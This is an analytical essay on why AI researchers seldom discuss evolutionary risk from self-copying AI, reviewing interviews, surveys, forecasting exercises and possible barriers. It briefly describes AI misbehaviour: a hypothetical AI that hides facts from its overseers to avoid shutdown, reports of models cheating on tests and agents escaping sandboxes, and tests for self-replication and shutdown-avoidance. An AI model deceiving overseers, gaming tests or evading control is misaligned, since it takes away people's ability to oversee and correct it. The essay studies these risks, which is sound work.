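In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers and published most of the transcripts on a website called *Interviews*. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two large conferences, in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes paid conversations of 40 to 60 minutes over Zoom. The invitations asked about the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety, which should have reduced self-selection by people worried about AI. But few people replied, and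 Gates thinks this biased the sample towards friendly people.

Gates explained instrumental convergence through an imaginary AI that runs a company. The AI learns that its plans fail when people switch it off, so it leaves awkward facts out of its memos to them. Of the 91 people who responded to this argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation. At least 15 of the 55 also called it invalid, which means many people were thinking aloud rather than giving a settled opinion.

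The most common objections were that nobody would give an AI a goal that led to such behaviour, and that people or other AI systems would supervise it. Boudry responds similarly to the evolutionary argument, saying that breeders will weed out dangerous traits. Researchers who trust supervision of a single agent might well trust supervision of a population too.

Gates also asked about the broader argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Again 55 people called the argument valid at some point, and 30 of these had never heard of AI alignment. Judging by the totals, about half of those new to alignment accepted the argument, compared with just under two thirds of those who had heard of it. Many researchers therefore found an unfamiliar argument plausible within minutes of hearing it, which suggests that those who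 don't know the evolutionary argument are not necessarily hostile to it. However, some may have agreed because they were talking to someone who took the argument seriously, and agreeing in conversation is easier than objecting.

Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the participants and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. These figures are impressive for a single conversation, but the question about beliefs didn't cover the direction of the change. Only 45% of those who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Some people may have come away with a clearer idea of why they disagreed.

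During the interviews, 13 people said that they might be interested in working on the safety of advanced AI, but none of them later reported a new action. The 12 people who did report one had all either said that they weren't interested or not answered the question. The pattern may be an accident because the numbers are so small, but it is a reason not to treat a researcher's stated interest as a sign of what she will do.

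The analysis has other weaknesses. Gates didn't ask everyone every question, and tended to skip questions about safety work with people who had rejected the arguments. One assistant sorted most of the answers, and nobody checked all of the sorting.

These interviews are dated. Gates's example of recent progress was GPT-3, and ChatGPT wasn't released until November 2022. Since the interviews, there have been reports of models that cheat on tests and agents that broke out of a sandbox. A researcher who said then that she would need to see such problems in existing systems before taking them seriously may have changed her mind after reading these reports, without anyone repeating the argument to her.

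### Which texts researchers liked

Gates and Collin Burns then tested which introductions to AI safety appealed to machine-learning researchers, and published the results in December 2022 as *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*. About 28 randomly selected conference authors read or watched eight pieces and rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

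*More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, came first on all three measures. Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI came last overall, just below Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard. Gates and Burns thought highly of both and knew they were popular in the effective altruism movement. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and wanted empirical evidence.

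Participants read the pieces in a fixed order, so earlier ones may have affected the ratings of later ones. They were also not asked whether their estimates of the risk had changed. One reader of the results pointed out that some of the most popular pieces contain less about existential risk, and that people may prefer less demanding texts.

Still, the preferences suggest that the main papers on evolutionary risk are badly suited to this audience. Hendrycks relies on scenarios and a general theory of selection, and Müller and his co-authors rely on comparisons with cyanobacteria and rabies. Machine-learning researchers in 2022 would probably have preferred a controlled experiment, such as Pilgrim and colleagues' market simulation.

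### Eight weeks of argument

A short text or a single conversation may be too little to change an expert's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a much longer attempt, in April and May 2023. The institute brought together 11 people who were very worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were not. The worried participants were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended them. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events, and the other two were specialists.

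The sceptical and worried participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. At the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

| Group | Median probability of catastrophe at the start | Median probability at the end |
|---|---|---|
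| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Some of this small movement had nothing to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three said it was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

An earlier and larger tournament had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. Debate is sometimes more persuasive. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents on a joint study said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that none had, and about 41% said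 it was complicated.

These exercises show that intelligent people can understand an argument thoroughly and barely change their minds. They don't show how AI researchers would respond, because most of the sceptics were not AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and expected the world to change slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones.

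The evolutionary argument also has many steps: variation, heredity, strong selection, a tendency for selection to favour harmful traits, and the failure of human control. Someone who gave each of these five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who gave each step a 50% chance would give the whole argument about 3%. Two people can therefore know the argument equally well, disagree only moderately about each step, and reach very different estimates of whether it holds.

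The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as replicating itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. AI with such abilities would be very close to the point at which an ecosystem scenario could begin. Even so, the institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

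That figure is small partly because it averages over both possible answers. To illustrate how informative the better questions were, the institute gives the example of a sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.41%. A demonstration could thus more than triple a sceptic's estimate and still leave it far below the other side's.

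### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known researchers to have become much more worried about AI, and both have explained why. When he left Google in May 2023, Hinton said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In July 2023, Bengio told a US Senate committee that systems such as ChatGPT had led him and others to revise their estimates for human-level AI from decades or even centuries to perhaps a few years or decades.

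In both accounts, AI capability is the main reason for concern. Bengio knew the argument at least three years before he raised the alarm. In 2019 he joined an online debate about instrumental convergence that followed Zador and LeCun's article on why AI would not seek power. He seems to have changed his mind about how soon the argument would apply.

Arguments mattered as well. A surprising chatbot alarms only people who already have some idea why a more capable successor might be dangerous, and many researchers saw ChatGPT without drawing the same conclusion. Hinton's reasons for changing his mind were also partly theoretical. He argued that many copies of a digital model can share what each of them learns, which human brains cannot do. Müller and his co-authors give a similar argument as one of their reasons for expecting AI to evolve quickly.

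Two famous people's recollections of their own reasons are weak evidence about thousands of others. But their accounts match what the sceptical forecasters said would persuade them. If researchers in general are like this, the evolutionary argument might persuade few of them until AI systems visibly copy themselves and resist removal, and then many people would accept it quickly.

### A test of the evolutionary argument

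A proper test would have to separate what researchers already know from what they think after hearing the arguments. It should begin with an open question about how AI might escape human control, before any mention of selection. It could then pose a short problem, such as, "Two versions of an assistant work equally well, but users find one harder to delete. What happens to the mix of versions over time?" This would measure understanding better than asking people whether they know a term, because some may understand the idea without knowing the term. A list of terms could include an invented one, to show how many people claim knowledge they don't have.

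The survey would then assign researchers at random to one of four texts of equal length.

| Text | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| An article on AI with nothing about risk | How answers change without any argument |
| The argument of Müller and his co-authors | Whether the argument raises concern |
| The same argument with Boudry's reply | Whether concern survives the best objections |
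| Results of selection experiments, without the argument | Whether evidence persuades people more than theory |

The test has to include Boudry's reply because a researcher who learns more about evolution might reasonably become less worried. If the test presented only one side, it would measure how well that side persuades researchers, and its organisers could easily mistake this for the effect of learning more about evolution.

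Afterwards, everyone would estimate the probability of an evolutionary catastrophe and rank evolution against other dangers. They would also estimate the probability of any AI catastrophe, because naming a cause can inflate an estimate. Half of each group could answer questions about "natural selection" and half about "uncontrolled copying", to find out how much the biological wording puts people off.

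Such a test would need many more people than Field had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about

n = 7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If 40% of one group found the risk plausible and 50% of another did, the organisers would need about 380 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 1,500 in total, to detect the difference reliably. At Field's response rate, they would have to invite about 15,000 researchers, fewer than AI Impacts invited in 2023. With 22 people in each group, they could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more.

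The organisers should contact everyone again after six months and ask whether their concern has risen or fallen. They should also ask about particular actions, such as recording which agent each new agent came from or stopping agents from launching copies without approval. They would also need a separate sample of researchers at the frontier labs, with the companies' permission for them to answer anonymously.

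## What keeps the concern from spreading among researchers?

Until someone runs such a test, we can only explain from indirect evidence why so few researchers mention evolutionary risk. Perhaps barriers stop the argument from reaching them or getting a fair hearing. Or they may have met the argument, or one like it, and found it weak. A list of a researcher's main worries can't tell us which explanation is right, because an image recognition specialist who has never heard of Hendrycks would leave evolution off, but so might Boudry, who has read Hendrycks closely.

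Timing complicates both explanations. The UCL survey dates from 2024 and the interviews on automated AI research from 2025, so both predate the paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Hendrycks had already made his version of the argument, but most of the evidence on barriers is about AI risk in general or self-improving AI, so it applies to evolutionary risk only by analogy.

### Separate disciplines

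Most machine-learning researchers don't need evolutionary theory for their work, so they may not notice when a group of AI systems meets Lewontin's conditions. If this were the main reason the concern hasn't spread, we would expect the people who use evolution to produce software to have raised it first.

Lehman, then a researcher at Uber, led the collection of anecdotes that includes Charles Ofria's experiment. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), he found that experimenters in the field at the time mostly kept safety problems out of their work by the way they built their test worlds. Simulated robots moved around bare enclosures with nothing to break, and if a mutation made a robot fall over, it needed no repairs.

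Experimenters also seldom published the cases in which evolution exploited a badly chosen measure of success, so the literature understates how often this happens. When Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, he rewarded forward movement and got tall, rigid bodies that moved forward by falling over. Researchers tend to see such results as their own mistakes, so they adjust the measure and carry on.

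Lehman wrote mainly about accidents with systems that people deliberately evolve. He left open whether the safety plans then popular in machine learning would suit open-ended evolution, which has no fixed goal. His account is one researcher's view, is now seven years old, and was written to interest his colleagues in safety. Still, it suggests that knowing about evolution isn't enough to make people worry about its risks. A researcher who has watched programs evolve in sealed simulations for 20 years has seen them exploit loopholes many times without hurting anyone. She may also have good reasons to stay calm, such as knowing how hard it is to get software to keep evolving anything new.

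### Safety in research on self-evolving agents

Researchers who build self-evolving agents often use evolution as a metaphor for improvement. Gao and colleagues open their survey of the field with a saying about adaptation often attributed to Darwin, though they note that the wording isn't his. They treat safety as one of five things to measure, alongside how well agents adapt, remember, generalise and save resources. Of the 34 benchmarks (standard tests) in their main list, two measure safety, and both test an agent at a single moment. Gao and colleagues point out that no benchmark follows an agent over a long period to see whether risks build up.

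Other researchers have since begun to work on this. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that, in experiments of up to 800 self-modification steps, agents became less safe even when they learned from harmless tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 683 papers on this and related subjects, such as computer security.

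Chen and colleagues describe an agent that proposes several changes to itself, scores them for usefulness, checks whether they are allowed, and keeps one. If the scores and checks leave out something important, the agent may repeatedly choose changes that make it less safe. They call this "selection" and derive it from the way agents store and reuse information, without drawing on biology. This selection is among possible changes to one agent, whereas Müller and his co-authors worry about selection among copies. But Chen and colleagues also write about "descendants", meaning whatever an agent has derived from a faulty memory or tool, and find little evidence on whether anyone can repair them all. A company that had copied a faulty agent many times would face much the same problem.

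Researchers can work out much of the evolutionary argument from ordinary software problems. They are paying more attention to drift in single agents without any training in biology, so a lack of that training can't explain why they have neglected it. It may still help explain why they write less about AI that reproduces without permission, since someone who studies one agent at a time has little reason to think about populations.

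### Is the problem too little biology?

Boudry accuses many AI experts of being naive about psychology and biology, but his targets are people who worry about AI. His main example is the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of the future. Séb Krier, who works at Google, complained that the group's latest scenario assumes advanced AI will come as a "unitary" entity with drives of its own. The group replied that its scenario contains many AIs with many different goals.

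Boudry thinks this reply misses the point. He takes Krier's "unitary" to mean that each AI has a coherent set of drives, however many AIs there are, and thinks the group overlooked this because it takes such drives for granted. The group's other, better defence is that people at the labs talk about what AI systems want because this helps them predict what the systems will do. We can predict a chess program's next move by saying that it wants to protect its queen, without believing that it has feelings about the queen.

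If Boudry is right, researchers who learned more biology would worry less, and their present lack of concern would need no special explanation. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect that they would worry more. Both views could be right about different mistakes. A researcher might learn from Boudry that a language model has no instinct for survival, and from Müller and his co-authors that selection can spread programs without instincts. Comparing AI researchers who have studied evolutionary biology with those who haven't would show which effect is larger, but no one seems to have done this.

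### Separate research communities

Safety researchers might discuss evolutionary risk among themselves without reaching anyone else. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the division between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They took 6,442 papers in the two fields from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords to assign each paper and author to a field. The safety keywords included "self-replication". They then built a network linking coauthors.

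Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-author links were between people in the same field. If two groups of similar size mixed at random, the figure would be about 50%. Chains of co-authors from one field to the other were also longer than expected by chance. Five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of cross-field pairs, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random.

The division may be less sharp than these figures suggest, because many people work in both fields. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched keywords from both. The network figures seem to leave no room for them as a separate group:

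- When one author in a link worked on safety, the other did too in 73.5% of cases, so for every 100 links within safety there are about 36 that lead out of it.
- The equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%, so if all 36 of those links lead to ethics, there must be about 77 links within ethics.
- That makes 177 internal links out of 213, or 83.1%, which is exactly the published total.

Roytburg and Miller therefore probably left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to one side. They also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the difference between safety and ethics.

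A bigger problem is that the study compares safety with ethics, so it doesn't show whether safety researchers are cut off from the rest of machine learning. There is evidence that they aren't. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and 97.1% of them appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language processing.

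The topics of those papers may matter more than where they appear. Nearly three quarters of the 2,182 safety papers dealt with interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave well. Only 28 were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, control or biological risks, and none of the 19 safety topics concerns evolution or self-replication. Silva used a narrow definition of safety, read only titles and abstracts, and left out reports that labs publish themselves, where many tests of dangerous capabilities appear. Even so, a machine-learning researcher could perhaps attend every safety session at a large conference without hearing about AI that copies itself.

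Researchers also have limited time. The ten conferences accepted 20,160 papers in 2025, of which 1,282 were about safety. Someone who read one safety paper a day would need three and a half years to read them all. Many researchers may have missed the evolutionary argument, like most other arguments, because they did not have time to read about it.

The rival explanation is stronger among ethics researchers. Many of them know the case for worrying about extinction but reject it as a priority, because they think it draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Silva goes further and argues that safety researchers have left harm to Black communities out of what they count as a catastrophe. Ethics researchers who hold this view might expect evolutionary risk to be another distraction. That is a judgement about priorities, and better communication between the two fields might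 not change it.

### Academic culture

Participants in the 2025 interviews described universities as a hard place to discuss self-improving AI. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that someone who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics who don't criticise an idea can seem not to know enough about it. Participants also pointed out that AI researchers have promised a great deal over several decades and often failed to deliver.

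The remark about money came from a researcher at a frontier lab, who said that academics can't talk about such things or they will "lose funding or something". This is an outsider's impression of how universities work, and the vague wording suggests that the researcher had no particular case in mind. Evidence of grants that funders refused or withdrew would be much stronger.

If ridicule does silence people, it could also make them misjudge what their colleagues think. Suppose eight of the 40 people in a department are worried about self-improving AI, but only two say so. Everyone else will think that about 5% of the department is worried, when the true figure is 20%, and the six who keep quiet will feel more isolated than they are.

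Anonymous surveys reduce the fear of ridicule, because nobody can laugh at a respondent they can't identify. Few people in the UCL survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, so there probably isn't a large group of academics who worry about extinction above all else but keep quiet for fear of ridicule. Researchers with milder concerns may still be keeping quiet. Many more respondents in the AI Impacts surveys gave an existential catastrophe a substantial probability, and we don't know how many of them have ever told a colleague.

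The stigma also seems to be fading. Field and colleagues mention that ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, planned a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026. The growth in safety papers is further evidence, since academics review conference papers and could have rejected them.

Some academics gave technical reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. One doctoral student argued that current language models can't produce ideas that transform a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so. This doesn't answer the evolutionary argument, but people who have ruled out an intelligence explosion may feel that they have dealt with the evolutionary risks too.

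### Commercial interest

A company might discourage its staff from discussing dangers that could lead to regulation. It might also gain from discussing them, because saying that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. Sceptical interviewees told Field and colleagues that frontier labs depend on investors and therefore have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

The UCL survey gives some support to both possibilities. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Almost none of them named damage to the environment as their greatest worry, compared with 2% of university researchers. But they were more likely than university researchers to name hype (7% vs 4%) and jobs (9% vs 7%), which are also inconvenient subjects for an AI company. The team mentions no difference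 between the two groups in how often they named existential risk.

For evolutionary risk, the effect probably depends on the company. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central control over the copying of AI, which would suit a company that runs its models on its own servers but hurt one that publishes its weights. It would also disappoint many researchers who have no commercial interest, since most of the UCL team's respondents want advanced models to be open source. People who value open models have a reason to hope the evolutionary argument is wrong, and may look harder for its flaws than for its strengths. But they may also know more than its proponents about the benefits that would be lost under central control.

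### Secrecy

If companies keep their most advanced systems to themselves, outsiders may have no evidence that would worry them. Many of the 2025 interviewees expected companies to do this with AI that can do AI research, and one called it a large risk because "there's just less information".

One doctoral student expected labs to train a large model, keep it private, and sell smaller models trained on its output. This secrecy matters particularly for evolution because outsiders could study the smaller models but not their parent. If several public models shared a fault, nobody outside the lab could tell whether they had inherited it or developed it separately, and the lineage records that Rana and Singh want would be missing the parent model.

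Secrecy may also reduce the risk it hides, because the company keeps control over the copying of its models. In six interviews, people said labs would withhold powerful models partly to stop others from copying or misusing them.

Other participants doubted that secrecy would last. The founder of a start-up said people overestimate secrecy, because labs have to raise billions of dollars a year and need products to show investors. Others expected staff to leak news or move to rivals, and some thought governments would step in. So far, secrecy hasn't prevented research on self-modifying agents. University groups have done much of it with models that anyone can use, and Chen and colleagues were able to discuss the attack on Hugging Face as a case study within three months of it happening. But O'Donovan and colleagues, most of whose respondents were academics, warn that researchers' views will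 become harder to collect as companies take over more of the field.

### Extinction and science fiction

Some researchers may dismiss a concern as soon as it reminds them of a film. One person told the UCL team that they feared what people would do with "way more 'stupid' AI", not a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 or Skynet. Another complained that people talk about AI as if they lived in a science-fiction film, when they should understand it the way they understand a washing machine.

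These answers show that some researchers associate worries about AI with fiction. They don't show that anyone rejected an argument without reading it, and the first respondent may have thought carefully about rogue AI. That respondent might even like the evolutionary argument, which applies to simple systems as well as clever ones. But a newspaper headline about AI that evolves and escapes would remind readers more of Skynet than of a company choosing among versions of an advertising program.

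Terms such as "intelligence explosion" put off fewer interviewees than we might expect. Field and colleagues report that all but two of their 25 participants were comfortable talking about an intelligence explosion. A lab researcher who liked the word "singularity" admitted that people mock it. However, the participants had agreed to spend up to an hour on the subject, and anyone who found it ridiculous probably ignored the invitation.

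Some researchers may also distrust the concern because of the groups associated with it. Silva draws on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace part of the AI safety movement's thinking back to eugenics. A researcher who accepts that history may distrust any warning from the movement, and talk of breeding and fitness could deepen that distrust. She would then be judging the argument by its source, which is weak evidence of whether it is true.

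### Are the people closest to AI the least certain?

After studying the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a general theory of who feels sure about a technology. The engineers who built and tested these systems knew their weaknesses and had doubts, while people who relied on the systems without having built them were more confident. People who opposed the missiles or were outside the programme also had doubts. Uncertainty therefore falls and then rises with distance from the technology, and MacKenzie called the dip a "certainty trough".

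If AI follows this pattern, researchers at frontier labs should be less certain than those one step away from the newest systems. O'Donovan and colleagues write that their results support this idea and that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain, but they report no measure of anyone's certainty. They asked how much of each person's job involved AI (75% said "mostly", 20% "somewhat" and most of the rest "slightly"), which could have served as a rough measure of distance, but they don't compare how certain these groups were.

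The UCL team found that researchers worry about many different things, but people can disagree without being uncertain. Half of a group could be sure that AI will cause a disaster while the other half is sure that it won't. The UCL paper's closest measure of uncertainty is a question about whether companies may train AI on public text and images. Only 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public in another survey. MacKenzie's theory is consistent with this, because it places the public on the far side of the trough, but the comparison doesn't show whether uncertainty varies among researchers at different distances.

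The interviews seem to contradict MacKenzie's theory. Staff at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research, while academics were divided and several expected major obstacles. However, people can be confident that AI will reach that point and still be unsure what will happen afterwards. One lab researcher compared self-improving AI to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, because they couldn't see what lay beyond it. So the theory may be wrong about lab staff's views on what AI will be able to do, but right about their views on the consequences.

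Participants offered three explanations for the difference between labs and universities: academics who strongly believe in powerful AI often leave to join a lab, labs benefit from optimism, and lab staff see new systems early. A former lab employee said that people inside had heard many arguments for why progress would stop, and had then watched them turn out to be false. The three explanations imply different changes in a person's views over a career.

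| Explanation | On joining a lab | After a year there | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already more convinced than other researchers | Little change | Little change |
| Incentives | Much like other researchers | More convinced | Less convinced, once they no longer profit from the lab |
| Access | Much like other researchers | More convinced, if the systems are impressive | Still convinced by what they saw, but gradually out of date |

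Nobody has followed researchers in this way. The four former lab employees in the interviews had mixed views. This fits the incentives explanation, but people who doubt that AI will keep improving may also be more likely to leave. The three participants from other companies, two of them at large technology firms, had commercial reasons to be optimistic about AI, yet they mostly expected major obstacles. This is weak evidence that incentives aren't the whole explanation, and it fits either of the other two.

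The UCL survey makes selection more plausible. Researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry. Their enthusiasm would probably draw them to frontier labs, so people who join labs may already be both more excited about AI and more afraid of it before they see an unreleased model. Selection and access probably both contribute, but with so few interviewees we can't tell which contributes more.

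All of this concerns how certain people are about capabilities. People who work closely on language models may have little experience with software that evolves. Those with the most experience of it are probably the people who run populations of self-modifying agents, and no one has asked them how certain they are of their views.

### Which barriers have the best evidence?

The table ranks the barriers by how well the evidence supports each one as an explanation for the neglect of evolutionary risk.

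| Rank | Barrier | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate disciplines | Lehman's account of his own field, and the lack of long-term safety tests for self-evolving agents | Researchers have begun to study drift without help from biologists |
| 2 | Academic culture | First-hand accounts from interviewees | Few people, and conferences now accept many safety papers |
| 3 | Framing | Survey answers that mention science fiction | Nobody has shown that researchers reject the argument unread |
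| 4 | Separate research communities | Co-authorship data on thousands of papers | The data compare safety with ethics, not with machine learning |
| 5 | Secrecy | Interviewees' predictions about what labs will do | No measured effect on what researchers believe |
| 6 | Commercial interest | Small differences between companies and universities | It could increase concern or reduce it |

The division between research communities ranks fourth, despite having the most data behind it, because the data describe a different division from the one that matters here. Boundaries between disciplines rank first by a small margin, and even that evidence shows only that the subject falls between fields. Secrecy would rank higher if, for example, a company found that one of its systems had begun to copy itself and told nobody.

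We also lack good evidence that researchers have considered the argument and rejected it. Boudry, Friederich and Drexler have published detailed objections, but none of them is a machine-learning researcher. Yann LeCun is one, but he and Anthony Zador assumed in their 2019 argument that AI would not be a product of natural selection, which is the point in dispute. If many machine-learning researchers had considered and rejected the evolutionary argument, we might expect more of them to have explained why. But people rarely write papers about ideas they consider weak, so researchers' silence is only modest evidence that they haven't thought about it.
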